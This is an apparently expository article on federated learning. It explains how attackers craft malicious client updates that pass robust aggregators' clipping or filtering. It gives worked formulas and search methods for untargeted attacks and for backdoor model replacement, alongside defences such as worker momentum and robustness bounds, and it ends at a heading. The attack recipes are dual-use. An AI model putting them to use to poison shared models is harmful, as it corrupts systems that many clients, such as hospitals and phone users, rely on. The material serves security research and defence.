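# Attacks that optimise malicious gradients to pass a robust aggregator's clipping or filtering

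## How distributed training combines updates, and what an attacker can control

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant, or client, uses its own data to compute a vector of numbers, called an update, and sends only that to a central server. The server combines the updates into a change to the shared model. The clients may be millions of phones that improve a next-word predictor, with a small selection taking part at any time, or a few dozen hospitals that want a common diagnostic model but cannot share patient records. Companies use much the same arrangement to split a training job across machines in their own data centres, where it is usually called distributed learning.

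The server has no access to the data behind an update, so it cannot check that a client computed the update honestly. A robust aggregator partly addresses this problem by combining updates so that the result should stay close to the honest average even when some clients send arbitrary vectors. Most such aggregators shorten or discard updates that look abnormal. An attacker who can predict which updates will be accepted can therefore search among them for the most damaging one. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) formulates this search as an optimisation problem.

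### One round of training

Training runs in rounds of three steps. The server sends the current model parameters, $\theta_t$, to the clients. Each client computes an update $u_i$ from those parameters and its own data, and returns it. The server then applies its aggregator, the rule that turns the $n$ updates into one, and changes the model accordingly. In the simplest version the update is a gradient, a vector with one entry per model parameter that points in the direction in which the client's loss (its measure of the model's error) rises fastest. The server averages the gradients and steps the other way:

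$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, call this version FedSGD and distinguish it from FedAvg, which saves communication by having each client take several gradient steps before sending the resulting change in its parameters. In both, the aggregator receives $n$ vectors and outputs one. Plain averaging remains the standard choice, according to *ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software library for testing robust alternatives.

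The trouble with the average takes one line of algebra. Suppose client $n$ is malicious, knows the other updates, and wants the average to equal some vector $v$ of its choosing. It sends

$$u_n = n v - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i, \qquad \text{and then} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i + u_n\right) = v.$$

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for every weighted sum with non-zero weights. Reweighting the clients therefore does not help unless the server already knows which one to give a weight of zero. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that averaging a random subset does not help either if the attacker can also predict the server's random choices.

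For example, ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Nine are benign and send the value 1, and the tenth is an attacker who wants the average to be −1. The formula gives a malicious update of $-10 - 9 = -19$. This achieves the target average, but the update is nineteen times as large in magnitude as any other and has the opposite sign, so a server that inspected the updates before averaging them would notice it.

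### Clipping and filtering

Clipping keeps every update but limits its length. With a threshold $\tau$ and $\lVert u \rVert$ for the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector, the rule is

$$\mathrm{clip}_\tau(u) = u \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert}\right).$$

An update shorter than $\tau$ passes through untouched, and a longer one shrinks to length $\tau$ without changing direction. Norm bounding, also called norm clipping, does this with a fixed threshold and then averages the results; *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) includes it among the standard defences. With $\tau = 1.5$ in the example above, the attacker's −19 becomes −1.5 and the average falls only to 0.75. The model still moves the right way, a little more slowly. (Centred clipping, a variant, measures length from an estimate of the honest average instead of from zero.)

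A filter either keeps or discards each update. Many filters use distance, on the reasoning that an update must lie far from the benign ones to do much harm. Krum and Bulyan prefer updates with close neighbours, and minimum-diameter averaging keeps the most tightly packed group. Any sensible distance-based filter drops the −19 and returns exactly 1. Trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median are similar but work on one coordinate at a time. Trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, so it may use only part of a client's update.

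The acceptance rule is the part of the aggregator that determines which updates are used and at what length. The updates it lets through unchanged form its feasible region. For norm bounding, this region is a ball of radius $\tau$ around zero, so an attacker who knows $\tau$ knows the whole region. For a distance-based filter, the region depends on the other clients' updates and changes position and shape every round, so the attacker also needs some idea of the benign clients' updates.

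### The attacker

Of the $n$ clients, $f$ are malicious. The literature often calls them Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. The malicious clients may be fake clients that the attacker has registered or genuine devices that the attacker has taken over. They receive the model in each round, like every client, but can send back any vector. The attacker does not control the server or the benign clients.

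Malicious clients can also collude. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. A lone attacker gains little against this rule, but two or more can defeat it. All but one of them send vectors far from the benign updates, which pulls the overall mean away from those updates, and the last attacker sends that mean. The server selects it because no point has a smaller total squared distance.

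The usual assumption is $f < n/2$. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that the learning error can be arbitrarily large when half or more of the clients are malicious. Intuitively, if two equally large groups send different vectors, the server cannot tell from the vectors which group is honest. The condition must hold among the clients that take part in each round, and a malicious minority overall can be a majority in a round by chance. If 6 of 20 clients are malicious and the server draws 5 at random, malicious clients outnumber benign ones in about 13% of rounds. For this reason, Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round, which is reasonable for twenty hospitals but would be impossible with a million phones.

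In model poisoning the attacker writes the update directly, whereas in data poisoning a malicious client follows the protocol but trains on corrupted data. Some researchers regard the first, stronger kind of attacker as largely fictitious. Farhadkhani and colleagues respond that planning for it sacrifices little, because they prove that, for a broad class of loss functions, the best guarantees against arbitrary updates are already optimal against corrupted data. That result concerns worst cases, and the distinction still matters for estimating how much harm a particular attacker can do. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, existing data-poisoning attacks had limited success against robust aggregators, while directly crafted updates did substantial damage.

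Attackers also differ in what they know. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), sort them along two axes, which give four cases:

| | Benign gradients known | Benign gradients unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggregator known** | The strongest attacker, who can test a candidate update against the real rule and the real benign updates | The attacker knows the rule but must estimate the benign updates |
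| **Aggregator unknown** | The attacker sees the benign updates and must guess what a typical rule would accept | The weakest attacker, who must guess at both |

An attack built for a known aggregator is called tailored, and one built without that knowledge is called agnostic. An attacker could plausibly know the aggregator, since a service provider may publish the rule to win users' trust. The benign gradients are harder to learn, because the attacker would have to see what other people's devices send. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that the strongest attacker, who knows both, has limited practical significance, and Fang and colleagues use the full-knowledge case to estimate an upper bound on the threat. An attacker who cannot see the benign gradients computes honest gradients on the malicious clients' clean data and uses their average as a reference gradient, an estimate of what a typical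 benign client would send. The estimate is better when the malicious clients' data more closely resemble everyone else's.

Some theoretical work assumes a still more powerful attacker. In Chen and colleagues' model, the attacker knows all the data in the system and the server's random bits, and may control a different set of machines in each round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) instead fixes the malicious set for the whole of training, because a client's past behaviour would not help predict its current behaviour if the attacker could change identities every round. The paper shows that no algorithm could converge to the optimum against an attacker with that ability. One way to keep the malicious set fixed is to register participants in advance.

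An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. The damage is the drop in main-task accuracy (the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly) relative to the same training run without an attacker. A backdoor attack tries to make the model give a chosen answer whenever the input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, while behaving normally otherwise. It succeeds if backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, is high and main-task accuracy stays roughly the same. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider untargeted attacks the more severe threat because they can cripple the model for everyone. One could argue that backdoors are worse, since an operator will notice a model that has stopped working but may never notice a backdoor.

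### Why honest updates differ

If all benign clients sent the same vector, the server could easily defend against attackers by taking a majority vote, provided $f < n/2$. But benign updates differ for two reasons, which Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish in their 2024 analysis.

Sampling noise arises because a client usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data, not on all of it. Write $g_i$ for that gradient and $\nabla Q_i$ for the gradient on everything the client has. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is a bound on the expected squared distance between them:

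$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i - \nabla Q_i \rVert^2 \le \sigma^2.$$

Bigger batches help, though slowly. A batch four times as large halves the standard deviation.

Heterogeneity is the difference between the clients' data themselves. A phone whose owner writes in Portuguese pulls a next-word predictor in a different direction from one whose owner writes in English, however large the batches. With $\nabla Q$ for the average gradient over the benign clients, its measure $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared distance from that common gradient:

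$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{benign}} \lVert \nabla Q_i - \nabla Q \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2.$$

Both kinds of variation cause problems even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a version of MNIST in which half the examples came from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. With aggregators that choose a middle value, including Krum and the coordinate-wise median, the classifier learned only the two most common of the ten classes. The aggregators treated honest gradients from rare digits as outliers because they were unusual. Li and colleagues also found that some robust aggregators fail without any malicious clients when the clients' data differ in distribution.

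The server's acceptance rule therefore has to tolerate the normal variation among honest updates, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. A malicious shift smaller than the ordinary spread of the updates does not stand out in any one round. If the malicious clients repeat it in the same direction every round, the shift accumulates over many rounds while the benign noise tends to cancel out.

### Worker momentum

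One response is to shrink the honest spread. With worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its past gradients in place of the latest one. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, write it as

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t, \qquad m_0 = 0,$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how long the memory is. Substituting the formula into itself gives

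$$m_t = (1-\beta)\left(g_t + \beta g_{t-1} + \beta^2 g_{t-2} + \cdots + \beta^{t-1} g_1\right).$$

Now suppose that the sampling noise in each gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from round to round, as it roughly is when the client draws a fresh batch each time. Variances of independent terms add, and each weight enters squared. After many rounds the noise variance in $m_t$ approaches

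$$(1-\beta)^2 \sigma^2 \left(1 + \beta^2 + \beta^4 + \cdots\right) = \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.9$ the factor is $0.1/1.9$, or about 0.053. The standard deviation scales with the square root of this factor, so it falls to about 23% of its former value. At $\beta = 0.99$ it falls to about 7%.

A malicious shift is harder to hide when clients send momentums instead of raw gradients. A shift of half a standard deviation along some direction is unremarkable among raw gradients, but the same shift is about 2.2 standard deviations among momentums with $\beta = 0.9$, and about 7 with $\beta = 0.99$. Malicious clients can send any vector in place of an honestly computed momentum, but it has to fit among benign vectors that now lie much closer together.

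Momentum needs to be combined with a robust aggregator to work as a defence, because a plain average of momentums is as vulnerable as a plain average of gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) tested the combination with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. With momentum ($\beta = 0.99$), several robust aggregators came close to the accuracy of a run without attackers under all four attacks tested. Without momentum, the same aggregators lost accuracy under some of those attacks.

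At $\beta = 0.99$, more than a third of the weight falls on gradients over a hundred rounds old, which the client computed for earlier versions of the model. Raising $\beta$ brings the benign momentums closer together but can move their average further from the current gradient, so the server cannot simply raise $\beta$ towards 1.

What momentum leaves in place is heterogeneity. The weights in the running average sum to almost 1 after enough rounds, so a client whose gradients always lean the same way has a momentum that leans just as far. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) has a bound that makes the split visible. The average squared distance between the benign clients' momentums and their mean is at most

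$$3\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-f}\right)\sigma^2 + 3G^2,$$

where $G^2$ plays the part of $\zeta^2$ above. The noise term shrinks as $\beta$ approaches 1 and the heterogeneity term does not contain $\beta$ at all. If noise and heterogeneity each contribute a variance of 1, the total standard deviation is about 1.41 without momentum and still about 1.00 at $\beta = 0.99$. With identically distributed data the honest spread would have dropped by 93%; here it drops by 29%, and the attacker keeps most of the room to hide.

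## The attack written as a constrained optimisation problem

To use that room fully, an attacker needs the most harmful update that the server will still accept. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking State-of-the-Art Poisoning Defenses to Federated Learning*, write the search for it in a form that covers both clipping and filtering. Let $g_j$ be the update of benign client $j$, let $g_i^c$ be the crafted update that malicious client $i$ sends, and let $c$ be the distance beyond which the server would clip or discard it. The attacker solves

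$$\max_{\gamma}\ \max_{i,\,j}\ \mathrm{dist}(g_i^c,\, g_j)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}(g_i^c,\, g_j) \le c \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j, \qquad g_i^c = F(g_i^p,\, g^b,\, \gamma).$$

The last condition makes the problem manageable. A model may have millions of parameters, and searching over every vector of that size would take a great deal of computation. The function $F$ instead builds the crafted update from two vectors that the attacker fixes in advance, a malicious vector $g_i^p$ and the reference gradient $g^b$, so the attacker only has to find the scaling factor $\gamma$. In most of these attacks, $F$ traces a straight line, and $\gamma$ is the position along it.

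The objective and the constraint contain the same distance, so the attacker always does best by going right up to the threshold. Solving the problem therefore means finding the point where the line leaves the feasible region. The formula doesn't measure how much the crafted update damages the model. That depends on the direction of the line, so the attacker has to choose a good direction beforehand.

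An attacker who knows the aggregator can often compute $c$ from it. With norm clipping, for example, the relevant distance is the length of the crafted update, and $c$ is the clipping threshold $\tau$. An attacker who does not know the aggregator can set $c$ to the largest distance between any two benign updates, because a server that rejected updates for lying that far apart would also reject honest clients.

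### From poisoned data to poisoned updates

The method has a close relative in research on poisoned training data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied a defender who trains a classifier on data from outside sources. The defender first removes points that look anomalous, a step known as data sanitisation, and trains on the rest. The attacker adds some points of its own. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of points that the sanitiser keeps, $D_c$ the clean data and $D_p$ the poisoned data, the attacker's problem is roughly

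$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} L(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{test}}), \qquad \text{where } \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and the size of $D_p$ is fixed. The objective is the test loss of the defender's final model. Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because every candidate set of poisoned points leads to a different trained model. The problem is also circular, since the sanitiser computes its statistics from the mixed data, so the poisoned points can change $\mathcal{F}$.

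Koh and colleagues got around the circularity by repeatedly moving the poisoned points within a fixed feasible set and then recomputing the set. For sanitisers that measure distance from the average of a class, solving the problem once with a feasible set computed from clean data worked almost as well, because 3% of poisoned data cannot move the average far. They credit this simpler version to Steinhardt and others in 2017. With 3% poisoned data, and sanitisers that removed the most anomalous 5% of each class, Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%. None of the existing attacks they tested could evade the same sanitisers. They made the generous assumption that the attacker knows the clean training data and the test set.

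The paper also contains a result about concentration. A sanitiser that removes points far from their nearest neighbours will keep a tight cluster of poisoned points, however far the cluster is from everything else. One might expect clustering to weaken the attack, but Koh and colleagues prove that it need not. For two common kinds of two-class linear classifier, any model that the attacker can produce with many poisoned points in a convex feasible set can also be produced with just two distinct points, one per class. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.)

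If the server averages updates and the $f$ malicious ones lie in a convex region, their average lies there too, and $f$ copies of that average contribute the same sum. So the attacker loses nothing by giving all malicious clients the same update, and only has to search for one vector instead of $f$. A server could look for exact duplicates, but adding a little random noise to each copy defeats that check.

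Fang and colleagues applied constrained optimisation to the updates themselves. This is easier in one respect, since the attacker can run the aggregator directly and has no model to retrain. However, the feasible region changes every round, so the attacker has to solve a new problem each time, and the objective looks only one round ahead. Let $\theta$ be the model that the server would produce in this round without the attack and $\theta'$ the model it produces with it. Let $s$ be a vector with +1 for each parameter that honest training would increase and −1 for each that it would decrease. The attacker maximises

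$$s^\top(\theta - \theta'),$$

the total amount by which the attack pushes parameters back against the way they were going. Fang and colleagues expected these pushes to accumulate over many rounds. They also tried an objective that ignored direction, which worked about as well against Krum but much worse against trimmed mean and median.

Against Krum, they restrict the crafted update to the form $-\lambda s$, where $\lambda$ plays the part of $\gamma$. The other malicious clients send nearly the same vector, because Krum favours updates with close neighbours. The attacker then needs only the largest $\lambda$ for which Krum selects the crafted update. With $d$ parameters, this update has length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, and Fang and colleagues prove a bound that can be written as

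$$\lambda\sqrt{d} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K}{n-2f-1}} + R.$$

$R$ is the length of the longest benign update. $K$ is the smallest sum of squared distances from any benign update to its $n-f-2$ nearest benign neighbours. Krum selects the crafted update only if the sum of squared distances to its own $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours is at most $K$. Of these neighbours, $f-1$ can be copies of the crafted update at distance zero. That leaves $n-2f-1$ benign ones, and the distance to the nearest of them can be at most the square root in the formula. That neighbour's length is at most $R$, so the triangle inequality gives the bound. Fang and colleagues start $\lambda$ at this upper limit and halve it until Krum selects the crafted update.

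Attacking trimmed mean needs no such search, and the attack can work even when the server discards the malicious values, so it is not enough to consider only accepted updates. The best attack, in the sense of Fang and colleagues, sends values just outside the benign range in each coordinate, on the side opposite to the direction the parameter was moving. Suppose five benign clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, one attacker sends 6, and the server drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. The server drops the 6 but also the honest 1, so the average rises from 3 to 3.5.

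Shejwalkar and Houmansadr turned the search into a general recipe. Their objective is the distance between the reference gradient and the aggregator's output. Robust aggregators are generally not differentiable, so the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient towards the optimum. They fix a direction $p$ and search for the best $\gamma$ in

$$g^c = g^b + \gamma p,$$

using the aggregator only to test candidates. The same procedure then works for any aggregator that the attacker can simulate. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they continue after the first accepted candidate and look for a larger one.

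They also supply constraints for an attacker who does not know the aggregator. In the Min-Max attack, the crafted update may be no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other. This is the rule for $c$ given above. The Min-Sum attack limits the sum of squared distances to all the benign updates, which may not exceed the largest such sum for a benign update. That constraint is simpler than it looks. For $N$ benign updates with mean $\bar g$, and any vector $x$,

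$$\sum_{j} \lVert x - g_j \rVert^2 = N\,\lVert x - \bar g \rVert^2 + \sum_{j} \lVert g_j - \bar g \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so Min-Sum allows the crafted update to lie at most as far from the mean as the most distant benign update. If $p$ has length 1 and the reference is $\bar g$, the largest allowed $\gamma$ equals that distance, so no search is needed.

These two earlier federated attacks are untargeted. Yang and colleagues extend the approach to backdoors and newer aggregators, which requires a different starting point.

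### Starting from the reference or from a backdoor

An untargeted attack starts at the reference gradient, which is easily accepted, and moves away from it until it reaches the threshold, using the largest feasible $\gamma$. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions. The first is the exact opposite of the reference gradient, scaled to length 1. The second uses only the reversed signs of the reference gradient, so every parameter is changed by the same amount. The third is minus the standard deviation of the benign updates in each coordinate, because a larger change should be harder to detect in coordinates where honest clients already disagree. This third direction pushes all the parameters the same way in every round, regardless of which way honest training would move each of them.

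The choice of direction matters a great deal, because a distance constraint can guarantee that the aggregator accepts a malicious gradient but not that the gradient damages the model. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that, against Krum, the opposite-gradient direction reduced a classifier of purchase records to random guessing but improved a classifier of handwritten digits.

A backdoor attack starts at the other end, with a vector that would do the whole job if the server accepted it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call the method model replacement. The attacker takes the current model $\theta_t$ and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and triggered inputs to get a backdoored model $x$. The aim is to make the server's next model equal to $x$. Here an update is a change in parameters, so the server adds it:

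$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

Set the left side to $x$, number the malicious clients from 1 to $f$, and solve for what they must send between them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{f} u_i = \frac{n}{\eta}(x - \theta_t) - \sum_{j=f+1}^{n} u_j.$$

This is the algebra that broke plain averaging earlier, with a backdoored model as the target. The attacker may not know the benign updates in the last sum. Near convergence, though, they largely cancel out, since the model has little left to learn and the clients pull in different directions. Dropping that sum and dividing the rest equally among the $f$ malicious clients gives

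$$g^p \approx \frac{n}{f\eta}(x - \theta_t).$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues derived the version for one client, and the version with $f$ clients is from Yang and colleagues. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a multiplier of 100 in their experiments, and one malicious client raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in a single round under plain averaging.

An update a hundred times its natural length is easy to catch. The attacker therefore pulls it back towards the reference gradient:

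$$g^c = g^p + \gamma\,(g^b - g^p).$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is the full model-replacement update, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the harmless reference. The attacker wants the smallest feasible $\gamma$. Rearranging the formula shows what remains of the backdoor:

$$g^c - g^b = (1-\gamma)(g^p - g^b).$$

If the crafted update must use $\gamma = 0.9$ to be accepted, it keeps a tenth of the original displacement. That will not replace the model in one round, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a smaller multiplier still gave good backdoor accuracy. Malicious clients can also repeat the attack whenever the server selects them.

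Moving along a line is crude because it keeps whatever direction training produced. The attacker can instead include the constraint in the training of $x$. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) does this for a server that clips updates at length $M$. An attacker that plans to multiply its update by $b$ repeatedly projects the model back onto a ball of radius $M/b$ around $\theta_t$ during training. The multiplied update then has length at most $M$, so the server doesn't clip it. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) also combines projected training with model replacement.

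The attacker can also replace the hard constraint with a penalty on suspicious updates, which makes acceptance more likely but does not guarantee it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a term to the training loss that measures how anomalous the model would look to the server, weighted against accuracy on the main and backdoor tasks. In an experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one malicious client among ten added the ordinary training loss to its objective for stealth. Krum selected its update in 26 of 40 rounds, which was enough to install the attacker's chosen behaviour while the model continued to perform well.

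Against detectors that check only the size of the weights, Bagdasaryan and colleagues got better results by training freely and then scaling the update to the permitted length than by adding a penalty to the training objective. They suggest that unconstrained training puts the largest changes in the weights that matter most for the backdoor. Against more sophisticated detectors, adding the penalty worked better.

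### Finding the scaling factor

Once the line is fixed, each $\gamma$ gives a crafted update that satisfies or violates the constraint. To find the boundary, the attacker can keep one value that passes and one that fails, test the midpoint, and replace the endpoint that had the same result. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests narrow it by a factor of about a thousand.

This works only if the answer changes once between the two ends, which it does for Euclidean constraints. The vectors within distance $c$ of one benign update form a ball, and the feasible region is the intersection of all such balls. Balls and their intersections are convex, so a straight line meets the region in a single interval. If the attacker knows the benign updates and uses their mean as the reference, the interval cannot be empty, because the mean's distance from any $g_j$ is at most the average distance from the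 $g_k$ to $g_j$, and none of those distances exceeds $c$. If the attacker estimates the reference and the threshold from its own clean data, the interval is not guaranteed to be non-empty.

Under an angle constraint, the vectors within a given angle of a benign update form a cone, which is convex only if the angle is at most 90 degrees. The permitted angle can exceed 90 degrees when benign updates point in very different directions, and a line may then enter and leave the region more than once.

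Krum can select a malicious value even in one dimension. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. With nine clients and $f = 3$, Krum adds up each value's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and selects the value with the smallest total. The total is 0.0244 for each malicious value and at least 0.0304 for each honest one, so Krum selects −0.1 and the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest mean.

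Repeating the calculation for other malicious values shows that Krum selects any value between −0.04 and −0.22. It rejects −0.03, even though that is closer to the honest updates, because the three malicious clients are then close enough to the honest update at 0 to give that update an even lower total. An attacker who tested −0.03, saw it fail and then tried only values closer to zero would miss the whole effective range.

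In the same example, the upper bound of Fang and colleagues is 0.73. Their search halves it to 0.37, which Krum rejects, and then to 0.18, which Krum accepts, so the search stops there. A finer search gets almost to 0.22, a push about a fifth larger.

The step-halving algorithm that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr print can reach only values between 0.5 and 1.5 times its chosen starting value, $\gamma_{\text{init}}$. It moves up after a success or down after a failure, first by a quarter of $\gamma_{\text{init}}$, then by an eighth, and so on, and these steps add up to at most half of $\gamma_{\text{init}}$. In the Krum example, a search started at 0.73 would never get below 0.365 and would find no accepted update. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues uses the same step sizes, with the directions reversed for backdoors. Keeping track of one value that passes and one that fails, as described above,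 avoids the problem.

For Euclidean constraints the attacker can also skip the search and solve for $\gamma$ directly. Take a backdoor attack and one benign update $g_j$, and write $u = g^p - g_j$ and $v = g^b - g^p$. The crafted update minus $g_j$ is $u + \gamma v$, so the constraint is $\lVert u + \gamma v\rVert^2 \le c^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert v\rVert^2\gamma^2 + 2\langle u, v\rangle\gamma + \lVert u\rVert^2 - c^2 \le 0,$$

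where $\langle u, v\rangle$ is the inner product. The inequality holds between the two roots

$$\gamma = \frac{-\langle u,v\rangle \pm \sqrt{\langle u,v\rangle^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - c^2\right)}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

Each benign client gives one such interval, and the attacker needs a $\gamma$ that lies in all of them. The smallest such $\gamma$ is the largest of the lower roots. An untargeted attack uses the same formula with $u = g^b - g_j$ and $v = p$, and takes the smallest of the upper roots as $\gamma$.

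The extended version of the paper, *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), misprints this quadratic, swapping $\lVert u\rVert^2$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ and leaving $c$ unsquared. The error should not affect the experiments, since Yang and colleagues used the iterative search there. They preferred it because four or five steps were enough, so it took slightly less computation.

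### An example in two dimensions

Suppose four benign clients send (1.2, 0), (−0.8, 0), (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). Their mean is (0.2, 0), and the largest distance between any two of them is 2, so the attacker sets $c = 2$. An untargeted attacker moves against the mean, to $(0.2 - \gamma,\ 0)$. The benign update farthest from this point is (1.2, 0), at distance $1 + \gamma$, so the largest $\gamma$ the constraint allows is 1. The crafted update is therefore (−0.8, 0), the same update one of the benign clients sent. Min-Sum gives the same answer, since every benign update is at distance 1 from the mean.

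Now suppose a backdoor attacker begins with the model-replacement update (−9.8, 0). For the benign update (1.2, 0), $u = (-11, 0)$ and $v = (10, 0)$, and the quadratic is

$$100\gamma^2 - 220\gamma + 117 \le 0,$$

which holds for $\gamma$ between 0.9 and 1.3. (The misprinted coefficients would give a lower root of about 0.78, and an update 3.2 away from this client instead of 2.) The interval for (−0.8, 0) is 0.7 to 1.1, and the other two clients allow roughly 0.83 to 1.17. All four constraints hold from 0.9 to 1.1. The smallest value, 0.9, gives (−0.8, 0) again.

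Setting $\gamma = 1.1$ gives (1.2, 0), whose largest distance from a benign update is also 2. Both points score the same under the general formula, but (1.2, 0) lies on the opposite side of the reference and pushes away from the backdoor. The attacker therefore has to explicitly require the smallest $\gamma$ instead of relying on maximising distance.

If the server averages everything it accepts, one attacker sending (−0.8, 0) brings the average of the five updates to (0, 0), and training stops. With two attackers sending it, the average of the six updates is about (−0.13, 0), and the model moves backwards. A rule that selects updates can make the damage worse. With two attackers, minimum-diameter averaging keeps the tightest group of four updates, which consists of the two malicious updates, the honest one at the same point, and either (0.2, 1) or (0.2, −1). The average of this group is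 −0.55 along the first axis, about four times as far backwards as the average of all six.

Adding 0.8 to the first coordinate of every benign update moves the mean to (1, 0) but does not change the distances between clients, so $\gamma$ is still 1 and the crafted update is (0, 0). Two attackers now reduce the first coordinate of the plain average only from 1 to 0.67, so the model continues to learn at two thirds of its former speed.

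What differs between the two cases is the size of the honest signal relative to the honest spread. If the benign mean has length $\mu$ and each malicious client sends an update displaced by $\gamma$ directly against it, the average of all $n$ updates along that direction is

$$\mu - \frac{f}{n}\gamma.$$

The attack reverses training when $\gamma/\mu$ exceeds $n/f$, which is 3 with two attackers among six clients. The ratio $\gamma/\mu$ is 5 in the original example and 1 in the shifted one. Worker momentum helps by lowering this ratio. If the spread in the original example were entirely sampling noise, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ would shrink $\gamma$ from 1 to about 0.23. Two attackers would then reduce the average from 0.2 to about 0.12 instead of reversing it.

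The ratio also changes during training. The average honest gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, but sampling noise and heterogeneity need not shrink. The same two attackers may therefore only slow training in the early rounds but stop or reverse it in the later ones, so that the model learns at first and then settles at a lower accuracy than it would have reached without them.

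## Theory: how much harm an accepted update can do

An attacker's search finds the largest malicious change that one aggregator will accept in one round, whereas a proof is meant to give a limit that holds against every attacker. Most proofs set training aside and bound a simpler quantity, the distance between the server's output and the mean of the honest vectors when $f$ of the $n$ vectors it receives can take any value.

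### Error relative to the honest spread

The criterion that most recent proofs use comes from *Fixing by Mixing* and has the name $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. Let $A$ be the aggregator, $S$ any group of $n-f$ clients, and $\bar u_S$ the mean of that group's updates. The aggregator is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all possible updates and every such group,

$$\lVert A(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2.$$

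The sum on the right, divided by $n-f$, is the average squared distance of the group's updates from their mean, which we call the group's spread. The condition has to hold for every group because the server does not know which one is honest. It places no restriction on how the malicious clients choose their updates, so it covers both tailored and agnostic attacks.

An aggregator that satisfies the condition with $\kappa=2$ also satisfies it with $\kappa=3$, so a published $\kappa$ may be larger than necessary. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines $\kappa^*$ as the smallest value that works for a given aggregator. A single input on which the aggregator performs badly gives a lower bound on $\kappa^*$, but an upper bound requires a proof for all inputs.

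No aggregator can do better than

$$\kappa^* \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

One example is enough for the proof. Take $n=50$ and $f=10$, and suppose that 40 clients send 0 and 10 send 1. If the 40 are the honest group, their spread is zero, so the criterion allows no error and the server must output 0. But the honest group could instead be the 10 clients who sent 1 and 30 of those who sent 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.1875. An output of 0 then has a squared error of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, which is a third of the spread, the same ratio as $f/(n-2f) = 10/30$.

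In the second case, the malicious clients send exactly what most honest clients send. The error arises because a server that can withstand ten colluding clients must be able to ignore any ten clients that agree with one another, and those ten are sometimes honest.

With 50 clients, the bound rises from 1/8 when 5 are malicious to 2 when 20 are and 12 when 24 are. It depends only on the malicious share, so adding clients does not lower it unless a smaller share of the new ones is malicious. For example, the bound is 1/3 for both 10 malicious clients out of 50 and 100 out of 500.

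### Sharper bounds for Krum and MultiKrum

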